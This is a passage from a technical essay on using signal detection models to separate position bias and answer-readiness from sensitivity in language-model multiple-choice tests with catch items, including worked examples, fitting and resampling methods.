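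Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that asks each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option's text. Before correction, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on the position of the right answer. PriDe reduced this variation to 9.6 points, and the reversal method reduced it to 8.2. The reversal method also removed about a third of the flips, while PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged. Using both methods reduced the variation to 5.3 points.

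Reversing the order of the options swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from the first option to the last, but not a preference for the two outer options over the two inner ones. It can also make a language model consistently wrong. The share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

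Chauhan's majority vote used the original order of the options, its reverse and a rotation. It changed four answers on the 50 test questions, which raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. D was still the choice on 20 of the 50 questions, so the imbalance remained.

Reordering the options also can't remove clues in their wording. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models the options without the question. On the science test ARC, average accuracy was 38.4% in the original order and 38.2% after shuffling, both well above chance.

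None of these corrections measures how readily a language model answers when no listed option is correct. Suppose two responders have equal sensitivity, but one has criteria of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 for the four positions and the other has criteria of 1.5, 2, 2 and 2. The differences between positions are the same, so if both must choose an option, they behave identically in every order, and averaging would correct them in the same way. If they could answer "none" on catch items, the detection model predicts that the first would still choose a listed option about 59% of the time and the second about 13%.

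A tester who wants to estimate those criteria should still use balanced orders, but should record the response to each order separately. Averaging or voting leaves only one answer per question and discards the counts by position needed for the detection model. The unlabelled protocol's matching step always returns one of the listed options, so the tester should also pick out replies of "none" before matching. Otherwise, the matching step would turn a correct rejection into a false answer.

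## A first estimate from two error rates

Estimating a separate criterion for each position requires the full response table. A rougher estimate, with one sensitivity and one criterion for the whole list, needs only the false-answer rate and the false-abstention rate. Some papers report both rates, so anyone can make this estimate without rerunning the models.

### Treating each item as a yes/no trial

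This estimate ignores which answer a language model picks and looks only at whether it picks one. An answerable item counts as a signal trial, a catch item as a noise trial, and the choice of any listed answer as a "yes". If M is the false-abstention rate, the hit rate is 1 − M. The false-alarm rate F is simply the false-answer rate. Because z(1 − M) = −z(M), the yes/no formulas become

d = −z(M) − z(F)

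centred criterion = ½[z(M) − z(F)]

A positive centred criterion is a lean towards "none", and a negative one is a lean towards giving an answer.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) does the same arithmetic for language models working as agents, which should carry out some tasks and decline others. Between successive generations of DeepSeek's models, d barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the centred criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the centred criterion from 0.13 to 0.47. *AgentAbstain* counts declining as the "yes" response, so a positive criterion means a bias towards acting. Swapping the roles of signal and noise in this way leaves d unchanged and reverses the sign of the centred criterion.

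The contrast is starker on the Arctic questions of Wilcox and colleagues. Their published rates convert to a d of 0.31 for ChatGPT Astra and 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with centred criteria of +0.49 and −1.39 respectively.

### Answer pooling and its comparison condition

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* reports both rates for eleven language models that read text. Its main proposal is answer pooling, a way to make an old multiple-choice test harder without writing new questions. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long articles, the researchers combined all 20 options from five questions about the same article into one list. The model had to match each question to its answer, using each option at most once.

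Pooling lowers the chance of guessing all five answers from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2 million. It also makes wrong options harder to eliminate, because the list contains plausible answers to the other questions. Every language model lost accuracy, with Gemini 3.8 Flash falling from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list alone doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, every language model scored at least as well as it had on the ordinary questions.

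Each group of five questions included two catch items, whose correct answers had been deleted. The language models were told to write "none" where the answer was missing. The 300 groups contained 600 catch items and 900 answerable questions.

For comparison, the researchers also asked the same questions one at a time, with three answers and the option "None of these answers is correct." in random order. An answerable item listed the correct answer and two wrong ones, and a catch item listed three wrong ones, so the number of options didn't reveal the type of item. The wording of the "none" option also suits the detection model, because it says that the correct answer is missing, not that the model is unsure. The researchers turned off reasoning before the answer where they could and otherwise kept it to a minimum, so the rates are for answers given with little or no reasoning.

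### Converting the published rates

The paper doesn't calculate sensitivities or criteria, so the values of d and the criteria below are new calculations from its rates. The first table covers the comparison condition, with the printed none option.

| Language model | False-answer rate | False-abstention rate | d | Centred criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 18.0% | 2.18 | +0.17 |
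| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.0% | 27.0% | 1.79 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2% | 16.4% | 1.68 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.7% | 13.9% | 1.51 | −0.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.0% | 13.1% | 1.27 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.3% | 8.7% | 1.23 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2% | 10.9% | 1.18 | −0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.5% | 13.6% | 1.06 | −0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 18.9% | 0.99 | −0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.0% | 26.8% | 0.92 | −0.16 |
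| Gemma 3 12B | 56.3% | 14.6% | 0.90 | −0.61 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash have similar sensitivity and differ mostly in how readily they answer. Flash-Lite answers twice as many catch items, which on its own makes it look much worse at noticing a missing answer, but it also wrongly declines far fewer answerable items.

Sampling error supports this reading. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% margin on the difference in d (0.11) is about 0.22, so the difference could easily be chance. The margin on the difference between the centred criteria (0.42) is about 0.11.

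The contrast is weaker on RACE, a reading test drawn from school examinations, with only 190 items of each kind. Gemini 3.6 Flash has a d of 2.60 and a centred criterion of −0.08 there, and Flash-Lite has 2.37 and −0.26. The criteria differ in the same direction, but the difference of 0.19 is smaller than its margin of 0.24. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly declined 27.0% of answerable items on QuALITY and only 8.4% on RACE, so its caution may be specific to the harder test.

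These comparisons also assume that the evidence varies equally on answerable and catch items. In tests of human vision, it usually varies more when a target is present. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) reanalysed 11 datasets in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* and found that the standard deviation was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large with a target as without one. When the variation differs in this way, the usual formula overstates the sensitivity of cautious observers and understates that of lenient ones. In one example, two points with a true sensitivity of 1.18 give values of 1.33 and 0.67.

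Nobody knows the ratio for these models. If it were 1.5, the sensitivities on QuALITY would be 1.64 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 1.70 for Flash-Lite, which reverses their order. The sensitivities would still be close, but we can't tell from the two error rates which is higher.

Asking more questions wouldn't settle it. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had equal sensitivity but different bias. When the variances were unequal, comparisons of d′ found a false difference more often as the experiments got larger, until every comparison found one.

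### The same questions in the pooled format

Both estimates change when the questions move into a pool and the none option is no longer printed.

| Language model | d, printed none | d, pooled | Centred criterion, printed none | Centred criterion, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.18 | 1.80 | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.79 | 1.65 | +0.28 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.68 | 1.17 | −0.14 | −1.10 |
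| Gemma 3 27B | 1.23 | 0.61 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.45 | −0.39 | −3.03 |

In the pooled format, all eleven language models have a lower d and a stronger bias towards answering. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Flash-Lite no longer look equally sensitive, so their sensitivity should be reported together with the format.

A third condition helps explain the shift in bias. It listed three answers, as in the comparison condition, but allowed "none" only in the instructions. Flash-Lite answered 24.2% of catch items with a printed none option, 30.0% with the instruction alone, and 69.8% in the pool, so most of its increase came with the pool. Qwen3-8B's rates were 45.7%, 97.5%, and 99.8%, so nearly all of its increase came when the none option was removed from the list. The paper gives no false-abstention rates for this third condition, so d can't be calculated for it.

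The pooled estimate for Qwen3-8B is very fragile. The model declined none of the 900 answerable items and only one of the 600 catch items. The table therefore adds 0.5 to each count, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* does. If Qwen3-8B had declined one answerable item, its d would be 0.13 instead of 0.45.

### Correcting for the number of options

On a catch item with three wrong answers, a model has three chances to make a false alarm, so its criterion for each answer must be higher than the value the yes/no formula gives.

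Studies of visual search face the same problem. Barrett and Zobay (2014), in *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, asked people whether a display of 4 to 16 tilted bars contained a target. In their detection model, an observer reports that there is no target only if the evidence for every bar stays below one shared criterion. The equations of Sridharan and colleagues reduce to the same formula for "none" when all the criteria are equal. For the comparison condition, with its three answers and a none option, this gives

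P(none on a catch item) = Φ(c)³

P(none on an answerable item) = Φ(c)² Φ(c − d)

The second equation has only two factors of Φ(c) because an answerable item lists only two wrong answers.

Gemini 3.6 Flash chose "none" on 88% of catch items. Each of the three wrong answers therefore stays below the criterion with probability 0.958, the cube root of 0.88, which gives c = 1.73. On an answerable item, both wrong answers stay below the criterion with probability 0.958², or 0.918. The model chose "none" on 27% of these items, so the correct answer falls below the criterion with probability 0.27/0.918 = 0.294. This gives c − d = −0.54, so d is 2.27.

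The last column below shows the criterion that would give the most correct responses at each sensitivity, according to Sridharan and colleagues' formula. Here 40% of items were catch items, and the correct answer was in each of the three answer positions on about 20% of items.

| Language model | d, yes/no formula | d, corrected | Criterion c, corrected | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 | 1.59 |
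| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.79 | 2.27 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.68 | 2.20 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.51 | 2.04 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.23 | 1.76 | 0.72 | 1.27 |

The correction raises the sensitivity of each of the eleven language models by about half a unit and does not change their ranking. It matters more when a tester compares tests with different numbers of options, because the yes/no formula would give the same responder a different value of d on each test.

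The correction also reverses Flash-Lite's apparent lean towards answering. Its centred criterion was −0.14 under the yes/no formula, but its corrected criterion minus half its corrected sensitivity is +0.25. The apparent lean came from having three chances to make a false alarm. Compared with the best criterion for this test, Flash-Lite is close to ideal, Gemini 3.6 Flash is too cautious, and Gemma 3 27B answers far too readily. However, the language models couldn't aim for that criterion because the prompt didn't state the share of catch items.

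A corrected criterion still applies to only one list length. Human hit rates tend to fall as displays get larger, and Barrett and Zobay account for this by letting the criterion rise with the number of items. A language model's criterion might likewise be higher with ten options than with three.

For the pooled format, the correction depends on how many options the model effectively chooses among. Each list still had 18 options after the deletions, but when the pool was complete, 82% to 97% of choices were among the question's own four. Gemini 3.6 Flash has a sensitivity of 2.95 if all 18 options count and 2.11 if only the question's own options do, which is slightly below its 2.27 with the printed none option. The lower d in the pooled format may therefore come partly from the longer list rather than from weaker evidence.

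### Wrong answers counted as hits

The two-rate estimate counts any listed answer to an answerable question as a hit, even a wrong one. Of the answerable questions in the pooled format, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 85.6% and got 75.0% right. Flash-Lite answered 95.4% and got 75.3% right, so its hit rate is about ten percentage points higher even though it got almost no more of them right. Qwen2.5-7B answered 96.8% and got only 42.7% right, so more than half of its hits were wrong answers.

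The corrected detection model also predicts how the hits divide between correct and wrong answers. With the printed none option, it implies that Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the correct answer on about 69% of answerable items and a wrong one on about 4%. For Flash-Lite, the figures are about 78% and 6%. A tester could check this prediction by also recording accuracy on the answerable items.

### Position preferences in the two rates

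Assuming equal criteria can also bias the estimate of sensitivity. Suppose one responder has a sensitivity of 2.20 and a criterion of 1.35 for each of three positions, and another has a sensitivity of 2.40 and criteria of 0.9, 1.8 and 1.8. If the correct answer appears equally often in each position, both have a false-answer rate of about 24% and a false-abstention rate of about 16%, matching Flash-Lite's rates. The equal-criteria correction would give a sensitivity of 2.20 for both, which is too low for the second.

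On catch items, the first responder would pick each position about 8% of the time, while the second would pick the first position about 18% of the time and each of the others about 3%.

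## Fitting a sensitivity and a criterion for each position

A tester who counts responses by position can use the detection model to distinguish responders with the same two error rates and to estimate a separate sensitivity and criterion for each position. The procedure below combines the psychologists' method with the item designs and resampling methods that language-model researchers already use.

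### Filling the response table

Wilcox and colleagues' design, which has an answerable version and a catch version of every question, suits a test with four answer positions. Both versions should include the same none option. The design needs four wrong answers per question, but many benchmarks supply only three, so the tester has to write a fourth or use three answer positions.

The tester shows each version in four orders, moving every answer along by one place each time except the none option, which stays in place. The correct answer therefore appears in each position once. Every answerable row of the table covers the same questions, so no row can look easier because it has easier questions.

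The options in catch items need the same rotation. If an especially tempting wrong answer always came first, the language model would choose it more often, and this would look like a low criterion for the first position.

| Type of item | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Chose 4 | Chose none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in position 1 | hit | wrong pick | wrong pick | wrong pick | false abstention |
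| Answer in position 2 | wrong pick | hit | wrong pick | wrong pick | false abstention |
| Answer in position 3 | wrong pick | wrong pick | hit | wrong pick | false abstention |
| Answer in position 4 | wrong pick | wrong pick | wrong pick | hit | false abstention |
| Catch item | false answer | false answer | false answer | false answer | correct "none" |

If the tester shows each of 250 questions in four orders, in both the answerable and the catch version, the table will hold 2,000 responses, with 250 in each answerable row and 1,000 in the catch row. Unreadable replies should be left out, because counting them as "none" would raise every criterion. If the letters stay in order while the answer texts move, the criterion for position 1 reflects the combined effect of the first place and the letter A.

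Gupta and Sridharan (2024), in *Presaccadic attention does not facilitate the detection of changes*, used this kind of table for ten people who watched four striped patches while preparing to move their eyes to one of them. Sensitivity to a change was about the same at the patch the person was about to look at (1.10) as at the others (1.15), but the criterion was lower at that patch (0.06 against 0.24). A language-model test could likewise show a lower criterion for one position and no difference in sensitivity.

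The table has 20 free proportions and the detection model has eight parameters, which leaves 12 degrees of freedom for testing the model's fit.

### A two-option example with invented data

The arithmetic is easier to follow with two answer positions. Suppose a language model has a sensitivity of 1.5 at both positions, a criterion of 0.5 for the first and a criterion of 1.0 for the second. These numbers are invented. The detection model's equations give the following response rates, which may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding:

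| Type of item | Chose first | Chose second | Chose none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 81.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Answer second | 16.7% | 61.9% | 21.3% |
| Catch item | 28.7% | 13.1% | 58.2% |

Accuracy is almost 20 points higher when the correct answer comes first, although the language model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well in both positions.

Suppose we have only this table and want to recover the parameters. We start with the catch row, which depends only on the criteria. The language model chooses "none" when the evidence for each position is below that position's criterion, so Φ(c₁) × Φ(c₂) = 0.582. Many pairs of criteria satisfy this equation, but they divide the false answers differently between the positions.

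| c₁ tried | c₂ that gives 58.2% "none" | Predicted choices of first | Predicted choices of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.57 | 37.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 28.7% | 13.1% |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 20.9% | 20.9% |

Only the middle pair matches the observed catch row. With the criteria known, we can find the sensitivities from the rates of "none" on answerable items. When the correct answer is first, that rate is Φ(c₁ − d₁) × Φ(c₂). Dividing by Φ(c₂), applying the z-transform and rearranging gives

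d₁ = c₁ − z[P(none | answer first)/Φ(c₂)]

Here 0.1335/0.8413 = 0.1587, and z(0.1587) = −1.00, so d₁ = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. For the second position, the two criteria switch places, so the ratio is 0.2133/0.6915 = 0.3085. Then z(0.3085) = −0.50, and d₂ = 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5.

This calculation uses four of the table's six free proportions. The other two provide a check, because the recovered parameters also predict how often the language model picks the wrong answer in each answerable row. The predictions, 5.2% and 16.7%, match the table exactly because the detection model generated these data, but real data would not match exactly.

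### Finding the most likely parameters

In real data, each cell contains sampling error, and the hits may suggest a slightly different sensitivity from the rates of "none". Maximum likelihood uses every cell at once. It looks for the parameters that would make the observed counts most probable. If n is the count in a cell and P is the probability that the candidate parameters give to that cell, the quantity to maximise is

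ln L = Σ n ln P

The sum runs over all cells of the table (25 in a four-option test). It equals the multinomial log-likelihood, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the parameters.

Suppose the invented language model answered 200 catch items and chose the first option 57 times, the second 26 times and "none" 117 times. Criteria of 0.5 and 1.0 give a log-likelihood about 5.9 higher than two equal criteria of 0.72. These counts are therefore nearly 400 times as probable under the unequal criteria, although both pairs predict the same rate of "none".

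Fitting eight parameters requires a computer search. The computer starts from a guess, calculates the 25 probabilities by numerical integration, and adjusts the parameters until the log-likelihood stops rising. The yes/no formulas, applied to each position separately, give a reasonable first guess. The tester should also start from several other guesses, in case the likelihood has more than one peak.

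Sridharan and colleagues have published Matlab code for this search in Stanford University's digital repository. The scripts fit four alternatives plus "none", as needed here, and come with instructions for adapting them to forced choice. They also include a Bayesian method, which takes random steps through the parameter space, accepts steps according to how well they explain the counts, and returns a range of plausible values for each parameter. This method is slower but less likely to get stuck on a minor peak.

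The maximum-likelihood code also returns standard errors, which it calculates from how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. This calculation treats the responses as independent, which is wrong for a test that shows each question several times, so the tester needs to estimate the uncertainty by resampling instead.

### How well the fit recovers known parameters

Before applying the code to a language model, the tester can run it on simulated responses with known parameters. Sridharan and colleagues did this in 2014 for the two-location observer described earlier, who leans strongly towards location 1. They simulated 4,000 trials, half of them catch trials. Their supplement reports the following results:

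| Parameter | True value | Recovered value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at location 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| Sensitivity at location 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Criterion at location 1 | −0.25 | −0.27 | 0.03 |
| Criterion at location 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The Bayesian method gave nearly the same values. The fit correctly attributed almost all of the gap between the two hit rates to the criteria.

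This shows that the code works when the detection model is true and the trials are independent, but not that a language model behaves as the detection model assumes. Sridharan and colleagues also write that a detailed analysis of recovery accuracy was still pending. A tester should therefore repeat the exercise with four positions, the planned number of items and criteria similar to those expected from the language model.

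### What happens when the fit leaves out bias

A second simulation shows that wrongly assuming equal criteria can distort sensitivity estimates. Sridharan and colleagues gave both locations the same sensitivity at each of six target contrasts, with a maximum of 2.5, but set the criterion to 0.1 at location 1 and 0.7 at location 2. When they fitted separate criteria, their estimates were all close to these values. When they forced the criteria to be equal, the estimated maximum sensitivity at location 1 rose to 3.03.

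The distortion is larger for faint targets. At 20% contrast, the true sensitivity is 0.62 at both locations, but the equal-criteria fit gives 0.91 at location 1 and 0.33 at location 2. Someone relying on that fit would conclude that the observer was nearly three times as sensitive at the favoured location.

The equal-criteria fit clearly missed the data when Sridharan and colleagues plotted each location separately. But when they pooled the locations and plotted only correct and incorrect choices, the same fit looked good because its errors at the two locations largely cancelled.

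The same happens in the invented two-option example. If we average over the two positions, the language model answers 71.7% of answerable items correctly and 11.0% wrongly, and chooses "none" on 17.3%. A detection model with one criterion of 0.72 and one sensitivity of 1.46 predicts 72.3%, 10.3% and 17.3%. These predictions fit the averages closely, even though the detection model completely misses the difference between the positions. If we keep the shared criterion but estimate a sensitivity for each position from its rate of "none", we get 1.65 for the first position and 1.30 for the second, when both should be 1.5.

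Leaving out the catch items can cause a different error, an overestimate of sensitivity. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues discarded the catch trials and all "none" responses in an earlier version of their work, *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013), and analysed the rest as forced choice. The estimates of sensitivity were accurate when the criteria were −1 and the observer almost never chose "none", but they were far too high when the criteria were 2 and the observer raised false alarms on fewer than 5% of catch trials.

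Discarding "none" responses removes the trials on which the evidence was weak, so the remaining trials overstate the observer's sensitivity. A language model with a sensitivity of 1.5 and criteria of 2 at two positions would be right on 94% of the items it answered, and the forced-choice formula would convert that to a sensitivity of 2.25. Reporting a language model's accuracy only on the questions it chose to answer involves a similar selection. The error is largest when false answers are rare.

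### Testing the fit

The likelihood search always returns a best set of parameters, even if the detection model describes the language model badly. To test the fit, the tester multiplies the predicted probabilities by the row totals, which gives an expected count for every cell, and then calculates

G = 2 Σ n ln(n/expected count)

A larger G means a worse fit. If the detection model is correct and responses are independent, G with 12 degrees of freedom exceeds 21.0 only 5% of the time. That threshold becomes unreliable when many expected counts are below about five, as they often are for wrong picks.

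A randomization test avoids the threshold by simulating many tables from the fitted parameters and counting how many fit worse than the real one. Sagar, Sengupta and Sridharan (2019), in *Dissociable sensitivity and bias mechanisms mediate behavioral effects of exogenous attention*, applied this test to data from 45 people who looked for a change at one of four locations. The p-values ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, and the researchers concluded that the detection model fitted every person's data.

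These high p-values suggest that the test was too lenient. If the detection model were correct and the test well calibrated, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and more than half would fall below 0.60, but none did. One possible cause is that the parameters were fitted to the real table but not to the simulated tables it was compared with. A tester should therefore refit the detection model to every simulated table before making the comparison.

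Both tests assume that responses are independent, but responses to rotations of the same question are not. With a large benchmark, the tester can run a separate fit test in which each question appears only once, in one randomly chosen version and order. With fewer questions, the tester can estimate the parameters from half of the questions and check how well they predict the response table for the other half. All rotations of a question must stay in the same half.

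Fitting two simpler versions of the detection model also helps. One has a separate sensitivity for each position but a single criterion, and the other has a separate criterion for each position but a single sensitivity. Each has five parameters. If the single-sensitivity version predicts answers to new questions as well as the full version does, but the single-criterion version predicts them worse, the difference in accuracy between positions probably comes from bias.

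The tester should also check the individual cells, because a good overall fit can hide a large error in the catch row, which matters most for the criteria. If the fit is poor, the pattern of errors can help identify which assumption failed. Some of the likely failures are specific to language models.

### Resampling by question

A language model that doesn't know an answer is likely to get the question wrong in several orders, so four rotations contain less information than four different questions. *GYROval* gives a formula for the loss, which survey researchers call the design effect:

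design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of responses per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With four rotations and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 1,000 catch responses give about as much information on the overall false-answer rate as 400 independent ones.

The tester can allow for this by resampling whole questions, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

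1. Draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Bring along every response to each question drawn, including all rotations of both the answerable and the catch version.
3. Build a new response table and fit the detection model to it.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
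5. For each parameter, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

The tester should also calculate the differences between criteria inside each resample, because resampling by question can widen the interval for the average criterion but narrow the interval for the difference between two criteria. Suppose a language model picks the same wrong answer in all four orders of a catch item, which adds one false answer to every position. The four responses are strongly correlated, which makes the overall false-answer rate less certain, but they add no random imbalance between positions.

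Resampling should keep questions that share a source together. In a reading test with several questions on each article, the tester should resample whole articles. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies signal detection theory to language models' judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a text. The set of chat messages contained 300 texts in 61 groups, each consisting of a person's message and the AI versions based on it, so Laubrock resampled the groups.

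Resampling whole clusters instead of single items can have a modest effect on the results. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals drawn from 200 sets. Resampling whole sets made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single pairs, but the usual ranking of the models did not change. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a function that resamples clusters, but a tester would still have to supply the code that fits the detection model.

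The method works poorly with few questions. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items, each with 84 replies. One effect kept the same sign in 99.5% of resamples, but its p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18. In a few resamples the outcome almost never occurred, which made the standard errors unstable. More replies per item would not have solved this. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for standard errors of this kind, and a fit with eight parameters and rare false answers will usually need many more.

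### When the language model never chooses "none"

If a language model never chooses "none", the fit cannot estimate the overall level of the criteria. The search pushes all four towards minus infinity, because lowering them always makes "none" less likely. The reported criteria are large negative numbers that change with the starting guess, and their standard errors are huge or missing. The differences between the criteria are still stable.

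Those differences are still worth reporting. The tester can switch to DeCarlo's forced-choice model and use the equations in *Auditory Sketches* that allow a separate sensitivity for each option. With four options, this leaves five degrees of freedom for the fit test.

The data also put an upper limit on the criteria. If a language model never chooses "none" on 400 independent catch items, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of "none" is below about 0.75%. With four equal criteria, each must then be lower than about −0.54. Before accepting this result, the tester should use a few catch items with unrelated options to check that the language model can use the "none" option. Listing "none" with the other options, rather than mentioning it only in the instructions, may also help, as it did for Qwen3-8B on QuALITY.

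### When the language model makes almost no errors

A very good language model may choose "none" on every catch item. The criteria then tend to positive infinity, and the sensitivities increase with them.

Suppose the language model also chooses "none" on 2% of answerable items. This fixes criterion minus sensitivity at about −2.05, because z(0.02) = −2.05. A criterion of 3 with a sensitivity of 5.05 fits almost as well as a criterion of 4 with a sensitivity of 6.05. Both estimates are large, have wide intervals, and rise and fall together across resamples.

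Here the data give lower limits on the criteria and sensitivities. If all 400 independent catch items get the response "none", four equal criteria must each be above about 2.9, so the sensitivities are above about 4.95. These limits depend heavily on the assumption that the evidence is normally distributed, because they concern the distribution's extreme tail. It's usually better to report the raw error rates and say that the test was too easy to estimate the parameters.

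Harder questions are the best remedy. The tester can also mix difficulty levels and fit them together with shared criteria, as Banerjee and colleagues did with changes of several sizes. With four positions and two levels, the table has 36 free proportions and the model has 12 parameters. The harder questions provide the errors needed to estimate the criteria, which also helps fit the easier ones. This works only if the wrong answers are about equally tempting at both levels. If they aren't, the two levels don't share a zero point, and the tester should fit each with its own catch items.

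### Empty cells and negative sensitivities

A single empty cell usually isn't a problem for the fit. It adds nothing to the log-likelihood, and the other cells may still determine every parameter. If a language model never picks the third option on catch items but sometimes picks it wrongly on answerable items, those wrong picks keep the estimated criterion for that option finite.

Problems arise when a whole group of cells is empty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the yes/no formulas to people checking AI-assisted work for errors, recommends the usual correction of adding one half to each count. In a five-column table, this correction can largely determine the estimates. If a language model chooses "none" on all 20 catch items, adding one half to each cell gives a rate of 20.5 out of 22.5, which implies four equal criteria of about 2.0, whereas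 a perfect score on 200 catch items would give 2.8. A tester who uses the correction should repeat the fit with a smaller addition and report how much the estimates change.

Some resamples will contain empty groups of cells even if the original table doesn't. The tester should count the resamples in which a parameter goes to an extreme value and keep them, because deleting them would make the interval too narrow. If the parameter goes to an extreme in the same direction in more than 2.5% of resamples, the 95% interval has no finite limit at that end.

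The search can also return a negative sensitivity, which would mean right answers tend to produce less evidence than wrong ones. Sridharan and colleagues regard negative values as physically meaningless for a visual target, and in their simulations, requiring positive sensitivities gave the same estimates. For a language model, though, a negative value can be real. Laubrock found that some language models' answers ranked human and AI texts in the wrong order. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings scored between 0.20 and 0.34 on a measure where chance is 0.5. A shift in the criterion can't produce this result, because it affects both kinds of text equally.

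A true sensitivity near zero will often give a negative estimate by chance, so a tester who finds one should first check its interval. If the whole interval is below zero, the most likely causes are a wrong answer key, a mistake in matching responses to positions, or questions that mislead the model. A negative value at only one position suggests a matching mistake, because every position contains the same questions.

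### How many catch items to use

When there are too few catch items, the search finishes normally and the table may fit well, but the intervals for the criteria are wide. The sensitivity estimates are also less precise, because they depend on the criteria. Precision depends mainly on how often the language model gives false answers in each position. The margins below are approximate 95% margins for one criterion, calculated from the catch row alone and assuming independent responses.

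| False answers in that position | 100 catch items | 400 catch items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±0.34 | ±0.17 |
| 2% | ±0.57 | ±0.28 |

With a 2% rate, 100 catch items produce only about two false answers per position, so even the margin of 0.57 is approximate. The full fit does somewhat better because wrong picks on answerable items also help estimate the criteria.

If the intervals are too wide, the tester should add new catch questions before adding more orders of the old ones. Making the wrong answers more tempting also helps, as long as the answerable items get equally tempting ones. If new questions aren't available, the tester can fit one criterion for positions 2 to 4 and another for position 1. This gives a more precise answer to a narrower question, but the tester should choose the grouping before seeing the results. Otherwise a position that stands out by chance will look like one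 the model prefers.

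## Which assumptions fail when the responder is a language model

Sridharan and colleagues designed the detection model for observers watching a screen. A language model reads all the options before it answers and may give the same reply every time, so some of the detection model's assumptions may fail.

Wrong picks on answerable items can help check the assumptions. As in the two-option example, the catch row gives the criteria, and the rates of "none" on answerable items then give the sensitivities. These estimates predict how often the language model should pick a wrong answer when the right one is listed. More or fewer wrong picks than predicted is a clue to which assumption has failed. Nobody seems to have run this check on a language model, so most of the examples below use invented parameters, with equal criteria for all options.

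### Judging each option alone or against the rest

In the detection model, the evidence for one option doesn't depend on the others. Testers once ensured this by scoring each option separately. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) reports that the practice changed after a 2023 paper by Robinson and Wingate showed that a prompt listing all the options was easy to score and closer to how people take tests. Given such a prompt, a language model can compare the options and choose the one that stands out.

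Researchers who study eyewitnesses have examined the same possibility. In a police lineup, a witness sees a suspect among several "fillers" known to be innocent and can pick someone or reject the whole lineup. In experiments, some lineups omit the culprit and serve as catch trials. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* describes a six-person lineup that includes the culprit as one draw from the target distribution and five from the distribution for innocent faces, and a lineup without the culprit as six draws from the distribution for innocent faces.

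Wixted, Vul and colleagues (2018), in *Models of lineup memory*, compared three rules that witnesses might follow. In all three, a witness who picks someone picks the face with the strongest evidence, but the rules differ on when to pick at all:

- Under the independent rule, the strongest evidence must exceed a criterion, as in the detection model.
- Under the ensemble rule, the strongest evidence must exceed the average for the whole lineup by some amount.
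- Under the integration rule, the sum of the evidence for all the faces must exceed a criterion.

The table applies these rules to four options, with thresholds of 1, 0.8 and 3 respectively.

| Evidence for the four options | Independent | Ensemble | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, 1.7, 1.9 | first | none | first |
| 0.6, −0.8, −0.5, −0.9 | none | first | none |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | none | none | first |

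In the second row, the ensemble rule selects a weak option because the others are weaker. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggested that language models pick the least incorrect option. An ensemble rule could produce that behaviour without a low criterion.

The ensemble rule fitted the lineup data best. The integration rule fitted them so badly that researchers should probably abandon it, according to *Models of lineup memory*.

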